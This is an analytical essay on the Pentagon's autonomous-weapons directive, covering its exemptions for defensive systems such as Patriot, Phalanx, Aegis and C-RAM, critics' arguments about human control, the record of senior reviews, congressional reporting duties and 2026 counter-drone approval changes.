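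The Army connects a Patriot battery to distant radars so that it can fire at targets its own radar cannot yet see. The Army keeps the battery's automatic mode and plans to use it during heavy attacks. Patriot entered service long before the directive and has no earlier senior approval to rely on, and the planned automatic mode means it is not purely semi-autonomous. Whether the upgrade needs senior review therefore depends on what the battery defends. If it protects an occupied base against ballistic missiles, and its operators can stop an engagement in time, it is exempt even when the base is miles away. If the Army wants automatic fire to protect a city, the upgrade needs senior review.

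The distant sensors can weaken the case for an exemption because they give the crew more time to respond. For a slow attack drone flying at 50 meters per second, a radar that detects it 25 kilometers away gives the crew a little over eight minutes, while a linked radar that detects it at 100 kilometers gives them about 33. With that much warning, an attack by one drone is hard to describe as time-critical, though a raid of a hundred could still be a saturation attack. More data also creates more chances for error, as the false tracks of 2003 showed, but missing data is a risk too. The British inquiry found that poor communications had left the crew that shot down the Tornado without a full picture. The flow chart leaves both risks to testing.

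Suppose a C-RAM gun that can already shoot down rockets and mortar rounds gets software, trained on images, that lets it recognize small drones as well. Its algorithms and intended targets have changed, which are two of the changes that would send a previously approved weapon back for review. If C-RAM has no earlier approval, there is no approved version to compare it with. If the upgraded gun defends an occupied base, a crew supervises it, and incoming drones leave little time to respond, it meets the local-defense conditions and is exempt.

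The weapon would not be exempt if the software also let the gun fire automatically at people near the fence, or at a drone that was only watching the base from a distance, since watching is not an attack to intercept. If the software only pointed out drones to an operator, who then chose which to shoot, and the gun had no automatic mode, the weapon would be semi-autonomous.

Even with an exemption from senior officials' review, the Army must test that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data, confirm that the modification hasn't degraded critical safety features, and obtain a legal review of it. The technology must also be transparent to the relevant personnel and explainable by them, a requirement that Scharre connects to the rise of deep learning after 2012. Software that matches a radar track to a fixed range of speeds meets this requirement easily, but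 a neural network trained on thousands of pictures may not.

Suppose the Navy mounts a Phalanx on an uncrewed boat and lets it fire automatically while an operator on another ship watches. The 2023 exemption for uncrewed vessels applies if the boat is operationally deployed and the gun is defending it against materiel targets. The gun may then fire automatically at missiles, drones or attacking boats, whether or not the attack is time-critical.

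If the gun also protects a crewed destroyer nearby, that counts as networked defense of a crewed platform, and the stricter conditions on the kind of attack apply again. If the Navy sends the boat out to hunt enemy vessels, the gun's use is no longer defensive and needs senior review. The data link is the weak point in all these uses, because a design that let the gun keep choosing targets after the operator lost contact would fall outside both exemptions.

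### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It also requires a review every year to keep up with AI. According to Human Rights Watch, the earlier texts could each remain in force for up to ten years.

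The memorandum doesn't specify how the update should treat the exemptions or senior review. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI, which could favor wider exemptions or a faster review. It also requires rigorous testing and systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed." That is looser than the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, whose operator must be able to act before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the update adopted the looser definition, a weapon might qualify as supervised even if its operator could respond only after a mistaken shot.

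In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that June, Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a rapid update could endanger American and allied personnel. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment.

Others want the definitions to change. Just Security argued in July for updating them without an overhaul. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That change would make little difference to Aegis, which already combines radar, computers and missiles in one system. It could matter more for a base where separate software directs guns and missiles from several manufacturers, because the software might need its own exemption.

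No replacement text was publicly known by 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 exemptions are the latest known. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of the uncrewed craft that those exemptions newly cover. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo on a planned command that would unite the military's scattered drone efforts. Under the memo, the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

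## Whether the exemptions were written to fit weapons already in service

When Ashton Carter signed the 2012 directive, its exemptions covered most of what Phalanx, C-RAM, Aegis and Patriot were already doing. Critics say the policy gave official approval to existing practice. Different critics have made different parts of this case, and together they form an argument with four premises:

1. The conditions for exemption match the features of weapons already in the field.
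2. The drafters meant them to.
3. By writing existing practice into policy, the department presented it as acceptable human control.
4. That standard then carries over to new weapons.

The directive's text and its lead drafter's account support the first two premises well. The other two depend more on inference, because most of the research behind them concerns how armed forces around the world use air defenses rather than what the directive changed.

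### How closely the conditions match the weapons

Scharre writes in *Army of None* that all three classes exempt under the 2012 text are in wide use. His examples are homing munitions for the semi-autonomous class, Aegis for supervised defense, and jamming enemy radars for non-lethal force. In a 2018 talk about the book, he said that at least 30 countries use defensive systems of the same type as Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis.

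The conditions of the local-defense exemption closely fit a Phalanx on a crewed destroyer and a C-RAM gun at an occupied base. The exemption also uses the word "saturation", as do the rules that Aegis crews prepare for large raids.

However, the exemptions don't cover every weapon the United States had built. From the 1980s until the 1990s, the Navy had a Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile that flew over the horizon and searched for Soviet ships. People familiar with the missile told Scharre that crews who didn't know where the enemy was had little reason to fire an expensive weapon they couldn't recover. If the Navy had revived it after 2012, it would probably have needed senior review, because it searched for its own targets and wasn't defensive. The same is true of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which never entered service. The exemptions therefore match the weapons the armed forces were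 using in 2012 more closely than the weapons their engineers could make.

The 2012 exemptions are a weaker match for Patriot and for ships that defend one another. The wording doesn't cover automatic fire to protect a moving column of troops, which Patriot units used in 2003, and it is unclear whether it covers a destroyer defending a nearby carrier. If the drafters had wanted to approve whatever crews did, they could easily have included both. They may not have thought of these cases, or they may have seen no need to cover a Patriot mode that the Army had come to distrust. The premise that the exemptions were written to fit existing weapons holds for each weapon's typical use but not for every use.

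### What the drafters intended

The best evidence of the drafters' intent comes from Scharre, who led the drafting group. According to *Army of None*, the policy in effect leaves developers free to build weapons that use autonomy in ways "consistent with existing practices." He calls this a "green light." Any novel use outside the three classes gets a "yellow light," meaning senior officials must review it. He was summarizing the policy six years later, not quoting the group's deliberations, but his account leaves little doubt that the drafters modeled the exemptions on existing weapons.

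A rule that sends novel uses of autonomy to senior officials has to describe the uses that are not novel, so the drafters could have written the exemptions to fit existing weapons without wanting to shield those weapons from criticism. By 2012 the Navy had operated Aegis for almost 30 years, which gave officials a long record to judge it by. They had no such record for a new kind of weapon. At least one limit also had a safety purpose, since by Scharre's account it kept supervised weapons close to people who could shut them down.

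A critic could reply that Patriot's record included shooting down two allied aircraft in 2003. The local-defense exemption required only that the crew be able to stop an engagement in time, and Patriot's designers could say the system already allowed that. The directive's rules on training and controls addressed the kinds of mistakes made in those incidents, but they applied to both exempt and non-exempt weapons.

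Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, had been an Army air defender during the Cold War. He told Scharre that his unit never used the automatic mode of its Hawk missiles, but that he could imagine turning it on in an extreme situation, with only "fractions of a second" to decide. His answer suggests that officials regarded these modes as a military necessity that hardly needed an excuse, though he wasn't describing how the directive was drafted.

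### Whether an exemption approves the crew's role

The 2012 wording supports the critics' argument. Under its local-defense paragraph, supervised weapons that meet the conditions "may be used to select and engage targets," which reads as permission. The 2023 text reads more like a procedural rule because it lists weapons that "do not require the senior review."

An exemption means only that three senior officials don't have to examine whether the crew has enough control. It doesn't establish that the crew does, because exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment. In practice, though, a program manager would find it hard to argue that a use the policy expressly permits leaves the crew too little judgment, so the 2012 text implies approval of the crew's role without stating it.

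Early readers disagreed about what the directive as a whole had approved. *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, a short post by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, said the directive had given "clearance" to develop autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with possible waivers. Both readings go too far, since the 2012 text neither banned such weapons nor cleared them without review.

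Human Rights Watch later became more critical. In 2013 it described the policy as "voluntary self-restraint" that might not last, but its advocate Mary Wareham told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new text was "not a policy of self-restraint." Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the directive facilitates the continued development and acquisition of autonomous weapons as long as the department follows existing law, its own processes and ethical principles. This objection mainly concerns what senior officials may approve, so it does little to support the claim that the local-defense exemption legitimized older weapons.

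### The argument from decades of practice

Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss and Tom Watts, who study the politics of military technology, give reason to think that practice can set a standard even when no official states one. They define a norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate. An article in E-International Relations, which builds on a 2018 paper by Bode and Huelss, argues that small changes in how armed forces fight are likely to change norms on the use of force. On this view, people gradually come to accept practices that compromise human control.

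Bode and Watts apply the idea to air defense. During the Second World War, American naval gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand while a new gunsight corrected for the target's movement. As computers took over more of the work, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Bode and Watts argue that decades of this shift have made a reduced human role seem appropriate. They call the resulting control "meaning-less" in two senses: operators cannot deliberate properly about a particular target, and their role has shrunk over time.

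Their evidence has two parts. The first is a catalogue of 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range weapons, 11 area defenses and 6 defenses against ballistic missiles. They compiled it from public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, government fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press. Each entry describes the system's automated functions and major upgrades. Where they could find figures, they also recorded its response time and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much the machine does.

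The second part is a set of case studies of five shootdowns:

- Iran Air Flight 655, which the *Vincennes* destroyed in 1988;
- Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile hit over Ukraine in 2014;
- Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which a Tor-M1 system shot down over Iran in 2020;
- the two allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

Bode and Watts conclude that automation has left operators with a role both minimal and impossibly complex. They have less to do, but must judge quickly whether a complicated machine is wrong. This agrees with Hawley's findings on Patriot crews, but the two sources aren't fully independent, because Bode and Watts draw on his work.

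The catalogue lists a response time of about six seconds for several short-range weapons, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target and stop an attack in that time. But the figure measures how quickly the weapon can go from detection to engagement in automatic mode, which isn't always how long the operator has. By the earlier estimate, a crew could have more than a minute to check a slow missile detected far away. The six-second figure is a better guide to the operator's time when a target appears at close range.

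The two sources also have limits. Bode and Watts acknowledge that manufacturers may exaggerate or understate what their products do, that the rules for using them are often secret, and that a force may never use a capability it has. They call their entries indicative, not definite. The case studies all involve failures, so they can show how control breaks down but not how often. In the Iran Air case the crew decided to fire, so it is evidence of poor human judgment in a heavily automated system, not of a weapon firing by default.

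There is strong evidence that operators often have weak control, but it is harder to show that states consider weak control appropriate. They may consider it a poor arrangement made necessary by the speed of missiles. The US Army's decision to stop using Patriot's automatic mode suggests that at least one armed force found the operator's role inadequate. Bode and Watts accept that experts' concerns have led to some changes in tactics, but say that nobody has fundamentally reconsidered whether to keep automating. The argument also risks being circular, because if continued use is enough to prove that a norm exists, almost nothing could disprove it.

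Official statements are better evidence. Bode and Watts quote one from November 2014 by Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British Ministry of Defence. He said that people assessed every target in UK operations and authorized every weapon release. People also acquired the targets, except in a few cases involving defensive weapons aimed at objects, such as Phalanx. Britain had set these weapons apart much as the Pentagon had. But Astor insisted that even with Phalanx a person had to authorize the weapon's release, whereas the American exemption allowed it to fire unless someone stopped it.

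### What the directive adds to the practice

Bode and Watts describe the norm as something that policymakers understand implicitly and do not state. It began to form decades before 2012, so the directive cannot have created it. The directive could plausibly have strengthened the norm by putting part of it in writing, but their evidence doesn't test this.

Putting the practice in writing also serves one of their own aims, which is for states to disclose how they operate such weapons so that others can scrutinize it. Critics have much more to examine in a public text than in an unwritten practice. They can ask, for example, what "local" means or whether a crew could really have stopped an engagement.

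The dispute is largely about which limits can make up for an operator's lack of time. Bode and Watts distinguish three sources of human control: the weapon's design, restrictions on where and when forces use it, and the operator's part in each decision. They argue that design and restrictions on use should not outweigh the operator's part. Operators need to understand how the weapon chooses targets, know what is happening around them and be able to question its choices.

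In the local-defense exemption, by contrast, four of the five conditions restrict the target, the place or the kind of attack, and only one concerns what the operator can do. Readers who think narrow limits are enough will consider this a sensible safeguard, while those who agree with Bode and Watts will think the policy accepts weak supervision in exchange for a narrow task.

### Campaigners who accepted the same weapons

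Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 report that launched its call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, came out two days before Carter signed the directive. The dates are too close for either text to have been a response to the other, yet both treated defensive weapons as a separate class. *Losing Humanity* described Phalanx, C-RAM, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's Mantis as "one step on the road to autonomy," but classified them as automatic. It said they seemed less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and destroy incoming munitions.

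In the same report, Human Rights Watch had serious doubts about how these weapons were supervised. It quoted the robotics expert Peter Singer, who wrote that a C-RAM operator has half a second to overrule the machine and that few are willing to try. That is far less than the 12 seconds estimated earlier for a mortar round, but either way the operator has little time to think. Human Rights Watch also warned of falling debris in populated areas and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine despite signs that it is wrong. It concluded that these weapons needed further study.

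By April 2013, Human Rights Watch no longer raised those doubts when discussing the exemption. It criticized other matters, such as waivers, testing, the vague word "appropriate" and the policy's expiry date.

The organization had already set these defenses apart from the weapons it wanted to ban before the directive appeared. That is a simpler explanation than official policy making the practice look acceptable, although that is also possible.

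Stephen Goose, another campaigner, took a similar view in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. He wrote that precursors with some human control were not the campaign's target but needed careful examination, and he included Mantis in his discussion. According to Bode and Watts, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went further in 2020, concluding that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to operate under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, aim at munitions and let a person override them.

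Several proposals for regulation could also permit such weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a single standard for every autonomous weapon may be inadequate, since milder forms of human control might be enough for certain defensive systems. Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic reports that most supporters of a treaty would prohibit weapons that target people or that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and would regulate the rest to ensure that people keep such control.

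So many of the Pentagon's opponents accept these weapons that the directive's wording can hardly be the main reason. Bode and Watts might answer that campaigners have absorbed the norm too, but campaigners give reasons that don't depend on habit: an incoming rocket is an object already on its way to kill someone, and destroying it usually saves lives.

Those reasons justify only part of the 2012 exemption. It barred selecting humans as targets, which excluded weapons designed to hunt people, the use campaigners fear most. But it still permitted automatic fire at a crewed aircraft, which an argument about rockets doesn't justify.

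### Whether the standard carries over to new weapons

On paper, the 2012 text limited which new weapons could use the exemptions. A drone that searches for tanks could not avoid senior review on the grounds that its software was similar to that of Aegis, because it would not be defending a crewed site or platform. Exempting only known uses can therefore restrain new ones, as Scharre's "yellow light" suggests.

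The department removed this boundary in 2023 by extending the exemptions to the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This change is the clearest example of the standard being broadened. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the four-legged robot.

Even so, the change came through a published revision and not through the gradual, unspoken process that Bode and Watts describe. It may also have had a practical cause. In his 2018 talk, Scharre discussed the Sea Hunter, a $20 million robotic ship with nobody aboard to fight off an enemy who tries to seize it. China had already taken an American underwater drone. Someone worried about such losses would want uncrewed vessels to defend themselves, whatever the Navy had done with Phalanx. (The 2023 exemption would not allow automatic fire at the boarders, because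 they are people.)

The evidence that people argue from defensive weapons to wider uses of AI is stronger. Bode and Watts quote Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that many weapons had contained artificial intelligence for 15 to 20 years. Given the speed of modern threats, he saw "no other answer" than to use it, though his argument was limited to missile defense. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues more broadly that human control is not the key to safe military AI. It cites ship self-defense in autonomous mode as a case where keeping a person in the loop can work less well.

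Neither example shows that a weapons program has adopted the weaker standard. Bode and Watts's catalogue can't show this either, because it contains only air defenses. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, Watts mentions a further study with Bode on loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they find a target. Those weapons are a better test because many are built to attack.

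Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, came closest to the reasoning critics fear. He told Scharre that the United States had possessed a narrow kind of lethal autonomous weapon since 1945: the Bat, a radar-guided bomb that homed in on a ship the aircrew had chosen. *Army of None* records that he saw no problem with it, or with the way Aegis uses autonomy. He was also comfortable with loitering munitions that choose their own targets, because commanders would assess the risk to friendly forces and civilians as they do now. He expected commanders to let weapons search larger areas as their computing power grew.

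Work's argument thus moved in a few steps from an old weapon to a much more autonomous one. But it started from a homing bomb rather than a defensive gun, so it applies more to the semi-autonomous exemption than to the one for local defense. Despite his confidence, the directive would still have required three senior officials to approve a loitering munition that chose its own targets to attack.

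## Whether the directive has constrained any weapon

It is hard to tell whether senior review has ever stopped or changed a weapon, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about its reviews. The directive could also have had less visible effects, by imposing requirements on exempt weapons or by discouraging people from proposing other weapons.

### The record of reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the 2012 directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." Human Rights Watch cites a Congressional Research Service report from the same year that also found no weapon known to have gone through the review.

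Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* offers two explanations. Either no proposed weapon had the mix of autonomy and lethality that triggers a review, or the Deputy Secretary of Defense had waived the review for any that did. The spokesperson's statement that no program had required review doesn't rule out waivers, but they seem less likely, because a program needs a waiver only if it requires review.

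A count of zero also has more ordinary explanations. The exemptions already covered the defensive weapons in service, and the directive doesn't regulate research or experiments. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were still experimental in 2023, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone meant to fly alongside piloted jets. Officials may also have overlooked a weapon that needed review, since the 2012 text didn't require programs to record why they were exempt.

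Allen wrote for CSIS in 2022 that no part of the department had "even tried" to get a weapon through the review. This is weak evidence that the process was rigorous, since nobody would have tried without a weapon ready to submit, though Allen called it perhaps the strongest evidence.

After the 2023 revision, the department stopped giving a total. At a briefing on 30 January 2023, it told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons, although the 2019 statement had given a total without naming any. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of similar answers. Bajak's *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Associated Press, 2023) reports that in November 2023 a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

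At a conference in August 2023, an unnamed official, a senior expert on autonomy, told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," and added that the details were "not unclassified." The remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered review, but it could mean only that the department had begun to apply its new procedures. It also doesn't show whether officials approved anything.

The 2019 statement is therefore evidence that no weapon had needed a review by then. The later refusals are consistent with no reviews, several approvals or a rejection, and they don't show whether the Deputy Secretary has ever granted a waiver. In July 2026 Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it hadn't.

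### What binds an exempt weapon

Aegis and C-RAM can avoid senior review, but the rest of the directive still applies to them. Its other duties constrain them only if they require something that the Defense Department's ordinary rules did not. Horowitz writes that the directive combines requirements that every weapon must already meet. He was answering the complaint that the policy slows development, so he had a reason to stress how little it adds. The 2012 directive's reference list partly supports him, because several duties rest on older policies.

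| Duty under the 2012 directive | Existing rule | What the directive probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Design the weapon to allow appropriate human judgment | The directive cites none | A new standard, but a flexible one |
| Test the weapon under realistic conditions | Ordinary acquisition testing | A specific duty to look for unexpected behavior in complex surroundings |
| Retest after changes | Ordinary acquisition testing | Detailed steps for checking software |
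| Complete a legal review | Policies dating from 2003 and 2006 | Little or nothing |
| Train operators | A military training policy dating from 2009 | A duty to certify that operators know the system's capabilities and doctrine |
| Obtain approval for uses outside the exempt classes | None, because the directive created the classes | A new limit on commanders |

Of the directive's requirements, legal review adds the least to existing policy. The Department of Defense told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that its general policy is to review every weapon it intends to acquire for consistency with domestic and international law. A new C-RAM gun would need that review even without the directive.

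The retesting rule in the Department of Defense's 2012 text is more specific. It requires a regression test, which checks that a software change has not broken something that worked before. Testers must also identify any new "operating states" and any changes to the "state transition matrix," which records how the system can move from one state to another, and then test each new or revised state. If the matrix has changed, the department's testing director can order a new operational test of the whole weapon.

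In 2003 a Patriot launcher fired as soon as it left standby and shot down a Navy F/A-18, which shows why such transitions matter. The accident didn't follow from a software change, so the retesting rule would not necessarily have prevented it. But the rule would require engineers updating Patriot to examine any new path from standby to firing.

The training requirement seems to have had less effect on Patriot, since Hawley still found crews' training inadequate five years after the directive appeared. A service can certify that operators have completed a course without giving them the expertise Hawley thought they needed.

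The directive's clearest addition is its limit on use, because acquisition rules govern what the department buys more than how commanders later use it. The 2019 statement suggests that no commander had by then sought approval for a use outside the exempt classes. The absence of requests wouldn't show that the rule restrained anyone, since the 2003 shootdowns, not the directive, turned the Army away from Patriot's automatic mode.

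### The belief that autonomous weapons were banned

The directive may have had its largest effect because people misunderstood it. Horowitz recalls that advocacy groups seemed to imagine the Pentagon "stockpiling killer robots in the basement," while many people in the department believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited. He argues that such myths hold back development because people fear the bureaucracy, not because the technology is limited.

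Allen's example of Colonel Pelini is especially relevant to air defense because Pelini handled requirements for counter-drone equipment. As CSIS points out, he believed the policy forbade uses that it allowed and expressly exempted from senior review. If the person who writes the requirements believes an operator must approve every shot, the department is unlikely to ask manufacturers for an automatic mode. The policy may therefore have discouraged some of the weapons it was written not to restrict.

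Allen's other example is weaker. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said that a person had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human. Allen treats this as a misreading of the directive, but Murray may have been describing his own rule, since a general can set a stricter one than the department does. He introduced it as "where I draw the line" and added that he thought it was "well within our current policies."

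Neither Horowitz nor Allen names a program that was abandoned because of the supposed ban. Horowitz worked in the office responsible for the policy, so he was well placed to hear what people believed about it, but he does not say how many proposals were dropped because of the misunderstanding. There is therefore good evidence that officials misunderstood the policy, but only indirect evidence that their mistake stopped a weapon.

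The review could also deter people who understood it, since a program manager might keep an operator in charge of selecting targets to avoid it. Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but that militaries field them as semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy alone. That would fit with programs avoiding the review, but the article attributes the restraint largely to technical problems, including hacking, unintended attacks and unpredictable interactions with the surroundings. Military leaders had also shown similar caution without any directive when they declined to field the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System.

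Other limits come from suppliers. In February 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic after asking to use its AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes." The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the company refused two uses, one of which was fully autonomous weapons, because it judged current models too unreliable. The directive would have allowed such a weapon if it passed the review or qualified for an exemption.

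### Klare's "green light"

If confusion held programs back, a clearer procedure should let some of them proceed. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association made this argument about the 2023 revision, telling Breaking Defense that the extra steps might look daunting but that he thought they were meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers," who would now know what criteria they had to satisfy. He said the earlier directive was more ambiguous and the new one "makes it easier."

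Klare worries about faster development and Horowitz wants to remove needless obstacles to it, but both accounts imply that the 2012 text restrained people partly because they didn't understand it. A rule that works this way is a poor safeguard because it discourages harmless proposals along with dangerous ones and stops working once people understand it.

Klare made this prediction within weeks of the revision. The official's statement in August 2023 that the department had "started that process" gives it some support, although better technology and the war in Ukraine could also have brought weapons to review. But Horowitz complained in 2025 that the old myths persisted even after the update, so at least some program managers had apparently not seen the revision as a green light.

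Horowitz also thinks the review can help a weapon gain acceptance, because officials who have examined an unfamiliar system may persuade hesitant commanders to trust it. If he is right, a completed review might lead the armed forces to use a weapon more, even if it also forced design changes.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has had better access to the record than the public since it began adding reporting duties to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. There are three:

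- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, with a description and the reasons for it.
- The act for fiscal year 2025 requires a report every year, through the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It must include any that received a waiver.
- The act for fiscal year 2026 requires notice of each waiver within 30 days of its issue. It also adds legal reviews to the annual report.

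A waiver notice must describe the weapon, explain why the department waived the review and estimate how long the waiver will last. According to the text published by AGORA, the notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The notice requirement also applies to "any successor directive," so the department could not avoid it by replacing Directive 3000.09 with another policy under the White House's June 2026 order.

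Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the law doesn't require a further notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. A waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual report either, so an open-ended one could continue unnoticed for years. They suggest requiring notice of extensions and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

Congress learns less about exempt weapons from these rules. A program that qualifies for the local-defense exemption needs no waiver, so Congress receives no notice of it. The annual report might cover Aegis and Phalanx, since both can select and engage targets in their automatic modes, but the department could argue that "lethal autonomous weapon systems" means newer weapons. Congress could settle the matter by asking for the records, required since the 2023 directive, in which programs explain why they are exempt.

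The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going further in June 2026. Its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027 would turn the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department could then no longer abolish the review simply by rewriting its own directive. The draft would also require weapons to have:

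- a way for operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

Records like these might have settled which mode the Patriot battery was in when it shot down the Tornado. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could show how often operators catch a mistake in time.

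The committee's text includes restrictions, but it largely endorses the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gives a central role to the department's testing office, whose proposed budget the Pentagon had cut by two-thirds.

Much of the text came from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and part of it from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly aimed to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force. The less detailed House draft would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note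 that the Senate draft doesn't directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still grant them.

These proposals had not settled the matter by late October 2026, when Congress was still considering safeguards, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026).

### How the Pentagon approves new counter-drone defenses

Defenses against small drones are the weapons most likely to follow C-RAM at military bases. A policy that Hegseth signed in December 2025 gave base commanders discretion to defend their airspace against drones, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment for bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s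 counter-drone pursuits*).

Many of these defenses may not be autonomous, and the memorandum doesn't make them so. Under the 2023 directive, jammers and guns with no automatic mode would usually be exempt from senior review. A gun that fires automatically would need the local-defense exemption. That exemption may be a poor fit for American bases because it covers only attacks, and the recent drone intrusions there have raised fears of surveillance.

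The four obstacles that the memorandum targets are all part of the ordinary approval process:

- **Network approval:** a single process for the whole department is to reduce the wait for tested systems from months to days or weeks.
- **Radio frequencies:** the department's chief information officer must recommend faster ways to approve their use.
- **Weapons safety:** a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
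- **Legal review:** lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

The list does not include senior review. But an exempt weapon needs only the approvals from these ordinary checks, so shortening them could affect a new base-defense weapon more than any change to senior review would.

The safety rule need not conflict with the directive. A software update normally changes a weapon's configuration, so the service would still have to retest it. It is difficult to decide whether a small update creates "a new risk," especially for software that recognizes drones from images and may behave differently after retraining. The directive's retesting rule has no exception for small changes.

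The memorandum also changes officials' incentives. Anyone who denies a request must give written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a summary of the department's announcement. Officials may also grant temporary or conditional approval if tests show low or manageable risk.

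Under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction," and completed legal reviews go to the department's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected version also omits a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, quotes a footnote that describes the changes as removing references to that deputy's post. The changes are therefore not evidence that the Pentagon has abolished legal review or changed the senior review.

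The September memorandum left the rules on operational use unchanged and did not authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety. But an official who doubts a weapon now has to justify that doubt by a deadline, in a record in which delay counts as a danger. This could be reasonable if drones are already attacking a base and the equipment is well tested. It is riskier for a new automatic mode, whose faults may appear only in untested conditions.

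### Evidence that would show an effect

The most direct evidence that the directive has constrained a weapon would be a decision by the senior officials to reject one, or to approve it only after changes. The program's earlier plans would need to show that the changes came from the review and not from cost, technical problems or the law of war. Whiplash, a project to build autonomous armed jet skis, could provide such a case. Just Security lists it among the projects that could eventually become fully autonomous weapons. The directive would have constrained Whiplash if, for example, its designers sought approval for it to attack enemy vessels automatically and the officials required a geographic limit.

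Evidence of deterrence would look different. A program office might have removed an automatic mode from its requirements and cited the review as the reason, or dropped a proposal after asking the department's working group whether it needed approval. For Pelini's office, researchers could compare its requirements from before and after someone corrected his misreading of the policy. If the office began asking for automatic modes after the correction, the misreading had probably held it back.

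For exempt weapons, the best evidence of constraint would come from ordinary engineering and command records. These might show that a regression test found a fault in an Aegis update that the Navy's older procedures would have missed. They might also show that a commander asked to use Patriot automatically outside the exempt classes and was refused, or decided not to ask because of the rule.

A long list of waivers would show that the review applied to real weapons but that the Deputy Secretary often set it aside. An empty list would be harder to interpret, because programs could be passing the review, avoiding it or qualifying for an exemption.
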